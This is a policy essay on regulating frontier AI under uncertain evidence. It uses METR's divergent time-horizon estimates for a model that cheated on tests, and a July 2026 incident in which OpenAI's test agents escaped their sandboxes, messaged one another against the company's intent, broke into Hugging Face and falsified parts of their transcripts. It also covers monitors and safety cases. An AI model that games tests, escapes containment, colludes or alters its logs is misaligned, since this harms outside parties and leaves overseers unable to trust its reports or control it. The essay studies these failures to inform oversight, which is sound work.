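A company can notice failing safeguards only if its tests and monitors work, and for frontier models they often don't. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested had risen from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Some tests are also faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI audited a leading coding benchmark and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

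### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to apply its measure of task length, the time horizon, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result therefore depended on how METR counted the cheating.

Suppose a law required strict safeguards for every model with a time horizon above 24 hours, which no existing law does.

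| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No strict safeguards |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Strict safeguards |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Strict safeguards |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring ordinary software skill. But a model that breaks into a grading system has shown an ability that a criminal would value, so the first row could understate the danger. A developer could reasonably defend the first figure and a regulator the last.

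Writing the scoring rule into the law would not remove the doubt, because the intervals in the first two rows both include 24 hours. If we treat each interval, roughly, as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale on each side of the estimate, the chance that the true figure is above 24 hours is about 12% for the first row and 89% for the second. METR also had little data at this length, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

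A legislature could choose a lower threshold, where the test works better, but most leading models would probably exceed it, so the law would no longer distinguish between them. The AI Act and SB 53 avoid the problem by using training compute, which developers can count fairly accurately. Compute is adequate for deciding which models a law covers, but it does not measure whether a model's safeguards work.

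InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common capability limits, which developers could exceed only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values on its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. A regulator that adopted this measure now would have to trust the result the developer reported.

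METR still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. So experts can sometimes give a regulator a useful opinion without a reliable measurement. But OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores, and its legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR said that this review had not changed its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

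Better test results can be hard to interpret too. The model's misconduct partly reassured METR, because it was fairly open and OpenAI had detected it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to evade detection. A law that rewarded developers for reducing the rate of detected misconduct could therefore reward concealment.

### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

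Suppose a regulator thinks GPT-5.6 Sol needed stricter safeguards, the developer cites the 11.3-hour figure, and no expert can settle the matter. The legal routes would resolve this dispute in different ways.

The British duty requires the developer to prove that further safeguards were not reasonably practicable, so uncertainty about safety counts against the developer. Under a rule on recognised good practice, uncertainty mostly counts against the regulator, which has to show that the developer departed from what its profession accepts. The regulator cannot show this if the profession accepts all three ways of counting, so the developer wins.

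Under a state-of-the-art clause, the developer may have to defend its choice of test, but it does not have to make up for the weaknesses of the whole field. If it used the best test available, the public bears the remaining risk. A presumption of conformity favours the developer even more. If a cited standard required companies to count cheating as failure, the authority would have to prove that this made the result misleading.

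The EU code requires signatories to leave a safety margin, so in principle uncertainty about risk counts against them. But signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company could set a very high limit and leave a generous margin below it.

Under a published framework, what an auditor can report depends on the company's wording. If the company promised to count cheating as success, the auditor can report it for doing otherwise. If it promised only to "assess autonomous capabilities", it can use any of the three figures, and the auditor has to decide whether that counts as substantial compliance.

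In an American negligence case, the injured person loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The EU's Product Liability Directive shifts some of that risk to the manufacturer by letting a court presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove.

These rules matter only once somebody brings a case. Before that, the developer has nearly all the evidence and decides whether to go ahead, so uncertainty favors it under every route that does not require prior approval.

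### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, taking many steps without human direction, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). They could install software through an internal service.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

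A bad test can create danger as well as fail to measure it, and the quality of this test was part of the cause of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from that group. METR found that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was unintentionally impossible. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

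The legal question is whether OpenAI had isolated the test environment adequately. In its favour, the company had tested and validated the sandbox, and nobody had known about the flaws. But the technical report by OpenAI also describes several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, staff investigated a security alert and traced it to the same kind of evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.
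- In early July, agents overloaded the internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring led it to investigate.

The table assumes that each route covered the test environment, which favours some of them. British safety law, for example, would not apply to a computer break-in that endangered nobody's health.

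| Legal route | Standard for judging the isolation | Who would have to prove what | When someone could first have acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonably practicable duty | All precautions whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to the risk | OpenAI, that it could not reasonably have done more | In late May, if the regulator had known about the first escape |
| Recognised good practice | Published information security practice | The regulator, that OpenAI departed from it | At any inspection |
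| State-of-the-art clause | The best isolation and monitoring available in July 2026 | OpenAI would have to justify its methods; the authority would have to identify better ones | Before the tests, if the authority had seen the plans |
| Presumption of conformity | A cited standard on isolating AI tests, which does not yet exist | The authority, that following the standard was not enough | When it had evidence to rebut the presumption |
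| EU code of practice | State-of-the-art methods, and acceptable risk before development continues | The Commission, that OpenAI infringed the AI Act | On 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers began |
| Developer's published framework | OpenAI's own promises | California's Attorney General, that OpenAI broke one or misled the public | When an employee or an incident report revealed a breach |
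| Liability for harm | The care of a reasonable developer | Hugging Face, that OpenAI was careless and caused its losses | After the break-in |

### What each side could argue

A regulator applying the British test would have a strong case. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. The company calculated that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The expanded system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI would find it hard to call that grossly disproportionate once agents had escaped. The regulator could also use the escape in May as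 evidence when estimating the probability of another.

A regulator enforcing a rule on good practice would have its strongest case on ordinary security. Many workloads shared login credentials for the internal service, and OpenAI removed them from new workloads only after the trouble in early July. Giving each program no more access than it needs is a long-established principle, and OpenAI's report endorses it. The regulator would have a weaker case on agents that cooperate and search for unknown flaws. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) notes that it is still unclear which standards and controls the industry should adopt to prevent similar incidents.

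Under a state-of-the-art clause, the parties would probably argue about whether any sandbox could have held. An authority would do better to rely on the monitors, which existed in July and which OpenAI was already using elsewhere, than on OpenAI's later statements. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training without live internet access as the responsible approach and acknowledged that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone, but that shows what OpenAI had learned by November.

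A presumption of conformity might have protected OpenAI at the worst moment, because a standard written in 2025 would probably have covered only known attacks. OpenAI also held the best evidence for rebutting the presumption.

The EU code requires more of OpenAI, but the Commission would first have to show that the Act covers tests. The Commission's enforcement powers also began about three weeks after the break-in, so OpenAI could dispute whether it can be fined for what happened in July.

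The framework route has an even more basic difficulty, because a company's framework may not cover the model involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both the Californian law and the AI Act, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Attorney General could argue that agents that escaped from a sandbox clearly got around oversight. But the framework does not commit OpenAI to covering every case, so an auditor might conclude that the company had kept its promises.

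Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving that OpenAI's sandbox was worse than anyone else's. It could focus on the decision to resume testing, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out. OpenAI would answer that it had fixed every flaw it knew about. In an American federal court, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would bar Hugging Face from using OpenAI's later improvements to prove negligence. Hugging Face could still use them to show that a precaution was feasible if OpenAI denied that it was.

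Under most of these routes, the strongest evidence concerns what OpenAI did after the warnings. Even without a mature science of AI safety, a judge can ask why a company restarted a test that had just gone wrong. Like lawsuits over smaller accidents, such evidence helps only where a danger gives some warning.

### How good the evidence is

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and its own investigation and planned remedies were outside their scope. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and how the company handled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, though METR wrote that the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

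The records are not entirely reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications it saw were small, but an auditor who relies on logs needs to know that the system being audited could alter them. The three people doing the analysis also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the work to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

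METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These investigations could take weeks or months and would require deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator could demand that access by law, whereas METR depended on an invitation in August.

### Safety cases

A safety case could make the developer assemble its evidence before a test begins. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers have long written safety cases in safety-critical industries. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the idea to both training and deploying AI systems.

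AISI reasoned that early models lacked the abilities needed to cause certain severe harms, such as irreversible loss of human control, so a developer could make a short safety argument based on capability tests. That becomes harder as models improve and test results differ as widely as 11 and 270 hours. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would work even if the model were dangerous.

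A safety case for OpenAI's July tests might have claimed that no agent could harm an outside system. That claim would depend on three others: that agents could not reach the internet, that monitors would notice any agent that did, and that staff would stop the run in time. OpenAI had test results to support the first, although they turned out to be wrong. It had nothing to support the second, because its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The third would have been hard to defend after staff let the June run continue. Writing the safety case would therefore have exposed two of the three weaknesses without any new scientific method.

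While the science of AI safety is immature, the main attraction of safety cases is that they require developers to justify specific measures. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) presents them as a way for developers to put the plans in their frameworks into action. A developer might promise "appropriate containment" in its framework, but in a safety case it has to explain why a particular sandbox is good enough for a particular model.

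### OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI would like this documentation to reach the level of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

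The guidelines address several of the failures in July. Developers would keep unalterable transcripts of agents' activity, and live monitors would automatically pause a run if a serious alert went unanswered. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Those in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

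The proposal has gaps. It covers training by reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model, and everyone with a veto works for the company. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure it would be enough but thought that full implementation would greatly improve on current practice. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so internal review can sometimes stop a release.

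### An argument is no better than its evidence

The online discussion *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* raises the concern that asking people to build an argument for safety encourages motivated reasoning. A team that has spent months preparing a training run will look harder for reasons to continue than for reasons to stop. Outside reviewers would help, particularly if somebody had the job of writing the opposing case.

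Even an honest team can lack the evidence it needs. In the same discussion, the researcher Joshua Clymer notes that a failure can be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in use. If 3,000 test runs produce no escape, a developer can be 95% confident that the escape rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Launching 30,000 agents could still produce as many as 30 escapes. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and if one escaped, it could tell the others how. The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same in tests as in use, which is doubtful if they can recognise a test.

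Combining safeguards helps less than it may seem, because a single flaw can defeat all of them. Suppose a sandbox, a monitor and an emergency stop each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Adding a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all three raises the total risk to about 1.1%, which is 11 times as high. OpenAI's technical report therefore calls for overlapping, independent controls. A safety case would have to show that the controls are independent, which is difficult when the models are good at finding connections their developers missed.

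Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, its new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. By then, OpenAI had studied that attack for weeks. An unplanned escape in September is more convincing evidence. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The September escape supports a claim that staff will hear about an escape quickly, but it counts against any claim that agents cannot reach the internet.

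For some dangers, there is not yet enough evidence to make a safety case. *Toward Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) sketches how a developer might argue that a model would not cause a catastrophe by scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims, but says the sketch lacks crucial details needed for a strong case. A regulator should be able to accept that a developer cannot yet make a strong case and refuse permission, since otherwise requiring safety cases will mainly produce longer documents.

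Bisconti and Galisai suggest a less drastic response for cases where nobody knows the right threshold. Standards could require a staged release, in which a provider gives more users access in steps and watches for early signs of harm. The July incident happened before any release, so for frontier models the stages would have to start during testing. A developer might run 100 agents with full monitoring and examine what they did before launching 10,000. That would have slowed OpenAI's evaluation, but it would have given the company a chance to find the impossible tasks and the unauthorised messages while few agents were involved.
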